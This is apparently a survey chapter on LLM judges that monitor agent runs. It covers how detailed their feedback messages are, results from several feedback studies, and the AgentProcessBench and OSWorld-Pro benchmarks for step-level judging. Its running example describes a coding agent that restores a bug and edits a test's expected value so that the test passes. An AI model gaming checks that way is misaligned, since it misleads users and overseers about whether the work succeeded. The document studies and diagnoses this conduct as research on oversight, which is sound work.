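A judge that interrupts a run can give only its verdict, add a diagnosis of the fault, or also name the next action. Magentic-One's orchestrator always writes the next instruction, while Pydantic lets the developer choose. A more detailed message can save the agent work, but it also contains more that could be wrong.

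### One fault, three messages

Take the earlier example of the coding agent that failed to fix the discount bug at step 4, then put the bug back and changed `test_discount` to expect the wrong value. After the test passes at step 6, a judge could send any of these messages:

| Level | Message |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The run is off track. |
| Diagnosis | The run is off track. Step 5 restored the original bug and changed the value that the test expects, so the pass in step 6 does not show that the discount works. The user asked for a fix to the bug. |
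| Next action | The diagnosis above, followed by: Run `git checkout tests/test_cart.py`, change the line in `cart.py` to `return total * (1 - percent / 100)`, and rerun the test. |

If the judge gives only a verdict, an agent that has just seen its test pass might review its steps and find the bad edit, but it might also dismiss the warning or start changing code that works. A diagnosis identifies the bad step and the reason, but the agent still has to choose a repair.

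The third message has the right formula, but its first command is risky. `git checkout` replaces the test file with the last version that the user staged or committed. If the user wrote `test_discount` without staging or committing it, the command deletes the test. The log doesn't rule this out. The agent could check with `git diff` first, but the message gives it no reason to.

A diagnosis can also give away the answer without recommending an action. For example, "The formula in step 4 treats 10 as a fraction instead of a percentage" leaves the agent little to work out. A developer who bans recommendations also has to decide whether the judge may explain why an attempt failed, or only how the work conflicts with the request.

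### The case for withholding actions

The most practical reason for the judge not to suggest actions, as the `git checkout` example shows, is that it usually knows less than the agent. The judge reads a log, often a shortened one, while the agent can open files and run commands. The judge may be able to tell from the log that a step broke one of the user's conditions, but not which repair would be safe.

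A mistake by the judge also does more damage in a command than in a diagnosis. The agent can check a diagnosis against the step it cites, but it may carry out a command before checking anything, especially if the message tells it to obey. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested one such message, which tells the agent to execute a supplied piece of code "without changes".

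In an evaluation, advice also changes what the score measures. If the judge supplies the formula and the test passes, the result reflects the combined ability of the agent and the judge. That is the right measure if the two will always work together, but it is misleading if the developer wants to compare agents or find out whether one can work alone. A diagnosis causes the same problem to a lesser degree, so an evaluator who wants the agent's own score should keep all of the judge's messages out of the run.

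### The case for naming an action

A warning doesn't help an agent that can't work out the fix from it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task whose tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, although the task description never gave that name. After each failure, the model received the failed test, which contained the correct name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function on the second attempt and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash mentioned the mismatch in its fourth attempt but kept the wrong name through all five. An explicit instruction to rename the function might have helped it pass.

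A judge that names the next action can also save the agent steps. An agent that receives only a diagnosis may need several attempts to find a repair that the judge could have stated in one line. If attempts are expensive or the run is near its limit, the run may end before the agent finds it.

How much detail an agent needs depends partly on how capable it is. A strong agent may need only to be told where the fault is, while a weak one may need to be told how to fix it. But a weak agent is also less likely to notice when the suggested fix is wrong.

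### What a bare failure notice is worth

Yen and colleagues had models submit a complete answer, gave them feedback if it failed, and let them try again, up to five attempts in all. Each new attempt included the earlier answers and feedback in its prompt. The comparison was five independent attempts with no feedback. The results below are for 40 tasks from HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, and show the percentage of tasks that each model solved within five attempts:

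| Model | No feedback | Only told that it failed | Shown the failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

The failure notice helped Sonnet a lot but didn't help Qwen. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out for itself why the code failed. On MBPP Pro, a similar benchmark, the notice raised Sonnet's score by 17 points and changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's by less than 3.

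Feedback from failed tests helped all four models, even though it contained no fix. For up to two of the failures, it gave the test's call, the correct result and what the model's code returned. This is closer to a diagnosis than to a recommendation, so the improvement shows that a model can gain a lot from feedback even when it has to work out the solution itself.

A trajectory judge could rarely match these gains. The tests were hidden, so the feedback revealed part of what the benchmark grades. The feedback was also always correct about whether the code had failed, because a program ran the tests. When a judge's verdict may be wrong, a bare warning is less useful because the agent has no evidence to check it against.

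Even good feedback does not guarantee a good revision. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from four benchmarks. By its labels, 44% fully addressed the feedback, 34% partly addressed it and 22% did not address it. In the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed.

Some revisions addressed every point but still failed because they broke something that had worked. In one task, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast against 18 requirements and reduced its failures from four to one over four attempts. The fifth attempt fixed the last failure but broke a requirement that had passed on the fourth. A judge that describes only the current fault can contribute to this, so its message might also need to mention conditions the agent already meets but could easily break.

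### What the writer of the feedback knows

The source of a critique's information can matter more than its form. Yen and colleagues tested this on tasks that require specialist knowledge from a supplied text, where a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. For five models with 30 tasks each, they counted the criteria that the first answer failed and calculated how many of them the best later answer met:

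| Feedback | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| None, independent attempts | 36.5% |
| Notice of failure only | 34.4% |
| Critique by a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| Critique by a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

Critiques written without the rubric did no better than no feedback, while critiques written with it doubled the repair rate. For two of the five models, the critic with the rubric gave explicit instructions and the critic without it asked questions, so the feedback differed in form as well as information. The other three models received questions from both critics, and their repair rates still rose from 31–44% to 70–75%. A critic that knows what the answer has to satisfy can therefore help a great deal without telling the model what to do.

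With the rubric, the two models that received instructions repaired 76% and 77% of their failed criteria, slightly more than the three that received questions. This small gap could come from the models rather than the form of the feedback, because the two groups contained different models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 received instructions and each wrote its own critiques, while GPT-5.2 wrote the questions for the other three.

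A trajectory judge seldom has a rubric, and in an evaluation it should not have one if the agent sees its messages. The closest legitimate substitute is the user's exact request, which is another reason to include that request in the judge's prompt.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, provide similar evidence from agents that use tools. They ran four agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a command-line environment, and then gave each agent feedback for a second attempt. The second attempt started in a reset environment with an empty conversation, so the feedback was the only thing carried over. The agents were not told whether the first attempt had succeeded, and neither was the model that wrote the feedback. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

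| Feedback for the second attempt | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, for comparison | 44.6 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| Advice based only on the task description | 41.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 43.8 |
| The raw trajectory, for the agent to reflect on | 38.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 46.1 |
| Another model's assessment of each action | 44.6 | 62.1 | 73.0 | 47.9 |
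| DENSE | 52.4 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 50.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the advice, the assessments and the DENSE feedback. Its advice helped little when written without access to the run, adding at most 4.5 points and lowering MiniMax's score by 3.4. With the trajectory and the DENSE method, it added 7.1 to 21.8 points. This supports the argument that a judge should not recommend actions when it has little evidence.

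DENSE does pass on actions, but it takes them from the record of the run. It groups the steps into subtasks, condenses failed attempts, keeps steps that the observations show worked, and lists what remains undone. In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent has to write a data summary and draw a chart. It writes the summary but finds none of the three plotting tools it tries. The feedback keeps the commands that produced the summary and reports that the chart and the tools are missing. A judge could follow the same rule during a live run and name an action only if an earlier step shows that it works.

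### Self-written and other-written feedback

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, three of the four agents had a higher pass rate when they received another model's assessment of each action than when they reflected on their own work. The gap was 6.0 points for MiniMax and less than 2 for GPT-5.5 and Kimi. DeepSeek did slightly better with its own reflection. This is weak evidence for using a separate model, because agents also had to analyse the raw trajectory when they reflected on their own work, but received a finished analysis from the other model.

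Yen and colleagues' results suggest the same but are even weaker evidence. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 40% with critiques from GPT-5.2 and 33% with its own. The corresponding figures were 27% and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 34% and 27% for Qwen3.6 27B. With about 30 tasks per model, each gap is only one or two tasks. The grader and prompt wording also differed between the runs.

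Self-written feedback can work when the critic has good information. Claude Opus 4.7, writing its own critiques with access to the rubric, solved none of the 30 tasks on its first attempt and half of them by its fifth. This is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models rate their own actions too favourably, because Opus had the rubric as an outside standard and had already received a failing result from the benchmark. A trajectory judge normally has to find the fault first, and the bias would do most harm at that step.

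### Four kinds of message to a running agent

Li and colleagues tested messages sent to the agent during a run. They recorded 1,864 trajectories from two agents, based on the open-weight models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The main benchmark was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps and tests check the final state. The others were ALFWorld, which has household tasks in a text environment, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

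For every step of every trajectory except the last, the researchers replayed the run up to that step, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. They measured the effect of the message as

Δ = S(τ′) − S(τ),

where S is the task score, τ is the original run and τ′ is the run with the message. They repeated this with four kinds of message, for about 82,000 continuations in all. This design covers the steps at which a judge would have stayed silent as well as those at which it would have intervened.

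The table below shows how much each kind of message improved Gemma's results on AppWorld, in percentage points. Without messages, the agent completed 69.0% of the tasks. "After the run" means the system rolled a finished run back to an earlier step and continued from there.

| Message | Writer | Contents | After the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The agent's own model | The current state and the first gap to close, without code | +0.8 | +1.0 |
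| Critic feedback | The agent's own model, checking a copy of the environment | A critique and a corrected next step | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Stronger-model assistance | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reasoning and the exact code to run | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Memory-based guidance | The agent's own model, with notes on past failures | A diagnosis, the next action and up to two more | +4.5 | +4.6 |

Memory-based guidance also did best on the other two benchmarks. The evidence for naming a specific action is mixed. Reflection, the only message that doesn't name one, did worst in four of the six comparisons across the three benchmarks. But on ALFWorld, when the system rolled back finished runs, reflection added 8.0 points and beat both critic feedback and the stronger model. The stronger model's ready-made code also did worse than the guidance from the agent's own model in every comparison, so the largest gain did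 not come from a more capable adviser giving more exact instructions.

The messages differ in too many other ways to credit the gains to the suggested action itself. The reflection message also tells the agent to reflect before every later action. The critic can inspect the live state of the apps, and it sends nothing if it finds no fault. Memory-based guidance includes a list, kept in the conversation, of mistakes the agent made on other tasks. The gains also depend on timing, because Li and colleagues trained a separate program for each kind of message to choose which runs to interrupt and at which step. Each program used measures of the agent's uncertainty, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words.

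Every kind of message could do harm. On AppWorld, a message at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of message. Part of this loss comes from rerunning the agent at all, since a rerun can't improve on a full score. When the researchers sent one guidance message in every run, the harm outweighed the benefit for Qwen on AppWorld, where its score fell by 9.9 points, but not on ALFWorld, where it rose by 16.5. They got better results when they set a cap of between 5% and 30% on the share of successful runs the program could interrupt.

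They also found that the step with the error is often the wrong place to intervene. In AppWorld runs that a message could rescue, the first step that a model judged incorrect usually came in the last third of the run, but a message helped most in the middle. Messages after steps judged incorrect also helped less than messages after steps judged correct. A judge can therefore identify the fault correctly and still send its message when it does little good, whatever the message contains.

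### A coach that can stop the agent from finishing

A judge can also affect a run by refusing to let it end. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, built an agent on GPT-4.1 that reads a code repository and writes a conclusion about it, such as a description of its architecture. After every step, a panel of judges assessed the agent's progress, reasoning and navigation. A coach then read their reports and chose one of three responses:

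- PASS sends no message.
- HINT adds guidance to the next tool result, which the agent may ignore.
- REJECT refuses the agent's conclusion, explains why, and makes the agent continue.

The coach and the judges all used DeepSeek-V3, a different model from the agent's. The coach's instructions were to leave the agent alone by default.

In 24 coached runs, the agent took 2.5 times as many turns and opened 3.4 times as many files as in uncoached runs on the same six repositories and four kinds of task, but its conclusions were less well grounded in the code. Other language models scored grounding from 0 to 1, and the scores fell from around 0.85–0.95 without coaching to a median of about 0.68 with it. Later in the coached runs, the agent mostly tried to conclude and was rejected again, and some runs reached the 100-turn limit.

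The agent seems to have responded to rejection by rewriting its conclusion more than by gathering evidence. In the extra part of the coached runs, it spent less of its time on close reading and more on notes and conclusions. A rejection that named the unsupported claim and the file to check might have worked better, but Zhuo and Liu did not compare messages. They also did not test HINT and REJECT separately, so either one could have caused the damage.

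Other features of the system could explain part of the result. The judges read summaries of the steps instead of the full record, so they could have missed evidence the agent had found. The coach merged several reports into one message, which may have obscured the most important point. Long runs can also push earlier evidence out of the model's context, and the experiment had no equally long uncoached runs for comparison. Both models are also old. For a developer, the safest lesson is to limit the number of rejections, so that a mistaken or unhelpful judge cannot trap the agent in a loop.

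### Quoting a failed action back to the agent

A message can do harm simply by repeating the agent's mistake. When a tool call fails, most agent software leaves the call in the conversation and adds the error message, on the assumption that the agent will then avoid that call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The measure compares the probability π of writing a failed call a before and after the failure enters the context C:

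G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where o is the error message. G is positive if the record of the failure makes the call less likely. It was negative for all six models, at about −1.03 per token, which means that each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable (e^1.03). Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call. Most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of it, so the models were mainly copying words from their context. Neither clearer error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Quoting the call again in the error message made repetition slightly more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong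 removed 76% of the effect.

The message the agent receives should therefore describe a failed action and cite its step number instead of quoting it. The judge can still be required to quote evidence, because software can check the quotation against the log and remove it before the message reaches the agent. The diagnosis in the discount example describes the edit to the test without repeating the command that made it.

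Describing a failed call instead of quoting it may help only a little. In live runs of a 500-million-parameter model on 24 tasks, descriptions cut the share of failed actions that were exact repeats from 31% to 16%, but the difference could be due to chance, and the agent solved eight tasks instead of ten. Deleting the failed call raised the share to 80%, because the agent was back in the situation that had produced the mistake and made it again. The copying effect also weakened as models grew larger, and Gumaan tested no models of the size developers normally use for demanding agent work. For those models, leaving out the quotation is an easy precaution with no proven benefit.

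A model that tends to copy commands from its context may also copy a command that the judge suggests, whether or not the command is right. Gumaan did not test this, but if it happens, correct suggestions would be more effective and wrong ones more dangerous.

### The missing comparison

The five studies differ in when the feedback arrives and who writes it:

| Study | When the feedback arrives | Who writes it |
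|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | During a run, or after rolling back a finished one | The agent's own model, except for stronger-model assistance |
| Yen and colleagues | Between repeated attempts, with earlier answers in view | Tests, a grader, the same model or another model |
| Zhuo and Liu | During a run | A separate model |
| Gumaan | During a run, and at single recorded decision points | Ordinary software, with no judge |
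| Liu and colleagues | Before a fresh attempt in a reset environment | A separate model or the agent itself |

None of these five studies isolates the effect of not suggesting a next action to the agent. Li and colleagues come closest, but the messages they compare also differ in evidence, in who wrote them, and in which instructions remain in the conversation. Results from repeated or fresh attempts also may not apply to a live run, where a bad suggestion can lead the agent to change files that nobody resets.

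A diagnosis is the more cautious default for a judge that sees only the log. The diagnosis should cite the step that went wrong and the condition in the user's request that the step broke. Recommending a next action is easier to justify when the judge can test the action in a copy of the environment, or when the log shows that it worked earlier in the run.

Li and colleagues' method would allow a direct test, because its memory-based guidance already has separate parts for the diagnosis, the next action and the actions after that. A researcher could replay each run from the same step with the full message, with only the diagnosis, with a bare warning and with no message. Since the judge, the step and the evidence would be identical, any difference in the final scores would come from how much the judge told the agent.

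## AgentProcessBench: labelling each step as helpful, neutral or harmful

Before a judge can tell an agent what went wrong, it has to find the right step. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, measured how well language models do this. Their March 2026 benchmark contains 1,000 trajectories in which people gave every step one of three labels:

- +1 for a step that is correct and clearly advances the task
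- 0 for a reasonable step that makes little or no difference
- −1 for a step that is wrong or harmful, for example because it misreads a result, invents evidence or breaks a rule

### How people labelled 8,509 steps

Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four sets and ran five agents on every task, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA of harder research questions. In BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the agent fulfils requests by calling software tools over several turns. In τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, it must follow a policy in customer-service conversations. The runs averaged about 4 steps on HotpotQA and 14 on τ²-Bench.

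Two people with computer science degrees labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion.

### Why exploration needs its own label

Most earlier benchmarks for judging single steps used mathematics, where a step is usually either valid or not. But an agent often has to try things to find out how its environment works. It may open a valid address and get an error, or run a sensible search that finds nothing. A judge with only two labels would have to call such a step a mistake, which penalizes necessary exploration, or a success, which rewards the agent for making no progress.

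Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, use only two labels for the same problem. They label failed searches and tentative guesses "non-error", and mark an error only where the agent commits to a mistaken or unsupported claim that affects its answer. These labels are enough to show where a run went wrong, but they don't separate useful steps from neutral ones.

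Under Fan and colleagues' rules, the label typically drops from neutral (0) to harmful (−1) when an agent repeats a failed action without meaningfully changing its approach. Magentic-One's stall counter similarly allows a couple of unproductive turns but not a series of them.

### How one error marks later steps

Fan and colleagues also use an error-propagation rule. After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it is also labelled −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to work that does not rely on it.

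Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to the first free slot after 15:00 on Thursday and to email the new time to their manager. In this invented run, the last column shows the labels if each step were judged without regard to earlier mistakes:

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Without propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the clinic's listed booking page and gets a 404 error | 0 | 0 |
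| 2 | Searches for the clinic and finds the current page | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | Reads the free slots (14:30, 15:30, 16:00) and concludes that 16:00 is the first after 15:00 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Moves the appointment to 16:00 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | Looks up the manager's email address | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | Emails the manager that the appointment is at 16:00 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | Rereads the list, notices the mistake and moves the appointment to 15:30 | +1 | +1 |
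| 8 | Emails the manager the corrected time | +1 | +1 |

Without the rule, the agent would get credit at steps 4 and 6 for competently carrying out a bad decision. The rule does not penalize step 5, because the manager's address is unrelated to the slot. The rule makes labels more consistent, but the judge has to work out which steps depend on which, and misjudging one step can make several labels wrong.

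Fan and colleagues score judges in two ways. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge and the annotators assign their first −1 to the same step, or in which neither finds an error.

A judge that labelled step 3 as +1 and got every other step right would have a step accuracy of 7 out of 8, or 88%, but it would wrongly identify step 4 as the first error. If it sent the agent a message about step 4, the agent would learn that the booking was wrong but not that it had misread the list.

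### Results for 20 models

Each judge received the task, the tool definitions and the complete trajectory. It was told to reason about every step before giving the labels, and to give a verdict on the outcome. It was also told to assess each step using only the information available at that point, but it could still read ahead. In the example above, the agent's correction at step 7 reveals the mistake at step 3. A judge reading a live run would not see later steps, so these scores may overstate how well it would do.

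The table shows eight of the 20 models. The first five columns give step accuracy and the last gives first-error accuracy, all in percent. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Judge | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | All steps | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 75.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 70.6 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
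| GPT-5.2 Chat | 71.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 70.4 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 72.3 | 70.9 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking (2507) | 70.0 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 35.8 | 65.0 | 57.9 | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.3 | 36.6 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 42.1 |

The best judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues suggest that tracing a failure to its root is harder than seeing that later steps are wrong. The gap widened on the longest quarter of runs, where step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

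Thinking usually helped, raising Qwen3 8B's step accuracy by 6.1 points, for example. But GPT-5.2's thinking version did worse than its chat version on BFCL and τ²-Bench. Fan and colleagues suspect that the chat version's training suits multi-turn dialogue. They also found that some judges marked sound steps as wrong because they read too much into rules or invented conditions.

### The lean towards "+1"

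The more common fault was leniency. Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash and the thinking version of Qwen3 30B and found that both gave "+1" too often. Qwen did this more often, which was the main reason for its lower accuracy. The judges missed small factual errors in long texts, repeats of actions that had already failed, and subtle misuse of tools.

Both models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled "+1". Whether a search was useful may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found, which is hard for the judge to tell from the step alone.

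Judges can also be too strict, depending on the prompt. Pisupati and colleagues' stricter prompt produced many false flags, and Wang, Feng and colleagues warn that a model asked to find errors in a full research trajectory may mistake harmless exploration for a fault.

Leniency can also produce a respectable score, because most steps in the benchmark are good ones. Fan and colleagues' statistics on the dataset make it possible to calculate what a judge would score if it gave every step the same label. On BFCL, 148 failed runs averaged 9.6 steps, of which 64.3% were "+1", and 102 successful runs averaged 11.5 steps, of which 91.8% were "+1". A judge that always answered "+1" would therefore score

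(148 × 9.6 × 0.643 + 102 × 11.5 × 0.918) / (148 × 9.6 + 102 × 11.5) ≈ 1,990 / 2,594 ≈ 77%.

The same calculation for each label and task set gives these approximate step accuracies, in percent:

| Constant answer | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 53 | 38 | 77 | 66 | 63 |
| Always 0 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Always −1 | 40 | 52 | 19 | 30 | 32 |

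On BFCL, 17 of the 20 models score below the judge that always answers "+1". That judge averages about 58% if the four sets count equally. The published overall scores pool all the steps, so sets with longer runs count for more. Scored that way, the always-"+1" judge gets about 63%, higher than eight of the models.

GAIA has the opposite pattern, because just over half of its steps are harmful. Ten of the 20 models score below a judge that rejects every step.

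A judge that always answers "+1" is still useless, because it never finds a fault. A model that scores 72% on BFCL and catches some of the harmful steps is more useful than this constant judge, which scores 77%. Step accuracy does not show this, but macro-F1 would, because the constant judge would score only 0.29 on BFCL. Neutral steps hardly affect step accuracy, because they make up about 5% of the total.

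A developer who wants to use a judge on live runs therefore needs to know its recall and false alarm rate for harmful steps. A lenient judge will rarely raise false alarms, but it will also miss many harmful steps.

### Whether the human labels are a fair standard

The annotators could see official solutions and the labels given by three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fan and colleagues told them to check every step themselves, but seeing these answers could still have influenced their judgement.

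To test for this, a separate group relabelled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' answers. Their labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps, while the original annotators agreed with each other on 89.1%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the answers probably made labelling easier more than they biased it. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the second group had different people as well as less information.

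The judges' scores also suggest that any bias was small. If the annotators had relied heavily on the models' answers, those models should have scored unusually well as judges. But with thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the final labels on 71.4% of steps and GPT-5.2 on 70.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers the annotators never saw, matched 78.3%.

The best judge's 81.6% is close to the second group's 84%. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that the judge agreed with the original labels nearly as often as other people did. Further gains in step accuracy could soon be hard to distinguish from differences of opinion among annotators. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also reports that judges agreed with people less on process than on outcome in all three of its settings, and attributes this to the greater subjectivity of process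 judgements.

### Newer models and trained judges

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, applied the same three labels and the propagation rule to 200 runs by coding agents on audio and video tasks. They tested five judges, most of them newer than those in the original benchmark:

| Judge | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 |
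| GPT-5.4 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.8 |

These scores suggest that step labelling is still hard for newer models. They don't show that GPT-5.5 is a worse judge than Gemini 3 Flash, because GPT-5.5 judged different and much longer runs, of about 31 steps each. GPT-5.5 did better at identifying the main type of error in a failed run, choosing correctly from six types 84.0% of the time. A judge may therefore identify roughly why a run failed and still mislabel many of its steps.

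Fan and colleagues trained a small judge on 800 of their labelled trajectories, rewarding it for correct step labels. Its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Five agents attempted each task, so some tasks may have appeared in both groups, which would make the 200 test trajectories easier to label.

Step labels are expensive, so Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried to train a judge without them in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge reasons about a run, labels each step and predicts whether the run succeeded, but training rewards only the prediction. They reasoned that a judge has to check the steps well to predict the outcome well. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked mathematics solutions, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for finding the first error from 60.3 to 85.2. On AgentProcessBench,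 the same model's first-error accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%, the best result of the three models they trained.

Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a looser link between steps and outcomes. A wrong mathematical answer usually comes from a wrong line, but an agent can fail without a clearly wrong step in its record, because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored without result. It is therefore risky to assume that a judge able to rate outcomes accurately can also tell where an agent went wrong, although the two abilities were correlated across the original 20 models (r = 0.81).

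### Using the labels to choose among eight attempts

Fan and colleagues tested one practical use of the labels. For each of a set of GAIA tasks, a judge read eight finished attempts and chose one. It could choose the first attempt that it thought had succeeded, the attempt with the highest share of "+1" steps, or use step labels to choose among the attempts that it thought had succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the chosen attempt was correct:

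| Judge | Outcome verdict | Share of +1 steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

Adding step labels to the outcome verdict helped every judge, but the gains are uncertain because the test may have been small. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 53. If the test had 53 tasks, Gemini's gain is one task and the thinking version of DeepSeek's is four. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, which needs no judge, scored 49.1%. Only Gemini and the thinking version of DeepSeek beat that by more than one task. A judge that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would have scored 77.4%.

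The propagation rule helped some judges but not all. When the judges labelled each step independently instead, DeepSeek with thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek without thinking rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues infer that the rule helps only if the judge can reliably follow an error through the steps that depend on it. A developer with a weaker judge may get better labels by leaving the rule out of the prompt.

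The labels are less suitable for comparing agents. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up early on hard tasks, which left it fewer chances to make mistakes.

Step labels are a weak reason to stop a run. Between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs were harmful, depending on the task set, and Wang, Feng and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs they studied. In failed BFCL runs, almost two-thirds of the steps were labelled helpful ("+1"). A correctly identified harmful step is worth reporting to the agent, but the agent may still finish the task.

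## OSWorld-Pro: judging progress towards subgoals on a computer

AgentProcessBench rates each step as good, neutral or bad. A judge can also report how far the run has got if the task is first split into subgoals. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that operate a Linux desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The benchmark, which NVIDIA published in September 2026, has 305 tasks split into 2,814 subgoals.

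The older OSWorld benchmark checks only the end result, so an agent that fails at the first subgoal gets the same score of zero as one that fails at the ninth. To tell such runs apart, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a list of subgoals for each task, and people corrected the lists. OSWorld-Pro excludes tasks whose subgoals did not have to be done in order. An average task has 9.2 subgoals, and an average run takes 55 steps.

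### Four questions about every step

Annotators answered the same four questions about each step:

- **Target:** which subgoal is the agent working on?
- **Feasibility:** can the agent complete that subgoal in the current environment?
- **Progress:** did the step visibly advance the subgoal?
- **Completion:** did the step complete the subgoal for the first time?

This produced 67,264 labels, four for each of 16,816 steps, and took more than 5,000 hours of work.

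The annotators' guide uses the example of a user who wants to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. Each of these is a subgoal. The run below is invented, with labels that follow the guide's rules:

| Step | What happens | Target | Feasible | Progress | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the presentation | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
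| 2 | It selects the last slide | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | It clicks "New Slide" and a slide appears at the end | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | It clicks next to the title box and nothing happens | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | It types the title in the box | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | It scrolls up and down to check the slide | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | It tries to save the file, but the only disk is read-only | 4 | no | no | no |

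Steps 4 and 7 both fail, but the agent should click again after step 4 and tell the user about the disk after step 7. The feasibility label distinguishes the two failures, while a judge that checks only for progress would treat them the same.

Step 6 gets a "no" because checking finished work normally doesn't count as progress. People saw progress in only 59.8% of steps, although the agents completed 65.3% of all subgoals. A judge that interrupted the agent after every step without progress would therefore interrupt it at about 40% of steps, even if every verdict were correct. This is a good reason to wait for several such steps in a row before interrupting, as Magentic-One does.

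### How one wrong answer affects the rest

Wang, Zhang and colleagues score the judge's answers on target, feasibility, progress and completion, in that order. Each question depends on the earlier ones, so an answer counts only if the judge got all of those right. Otherwise, a judge could get credit for a progress verdict about the wrong subgoal.

Suppose a judge labelling seven steps names the wrong target at step 6, wrongly calls step 7 feasible and misses the progress at step 2. Its target score covers all seven steps, its feasibility score six, its progress score five and its completion score four. If it answers the completion question correctly on those four steps, its completion score is perfect, even though it labelled only four of the seven steps entirely correctly. The later scores can therefore make a judge look better than it is.

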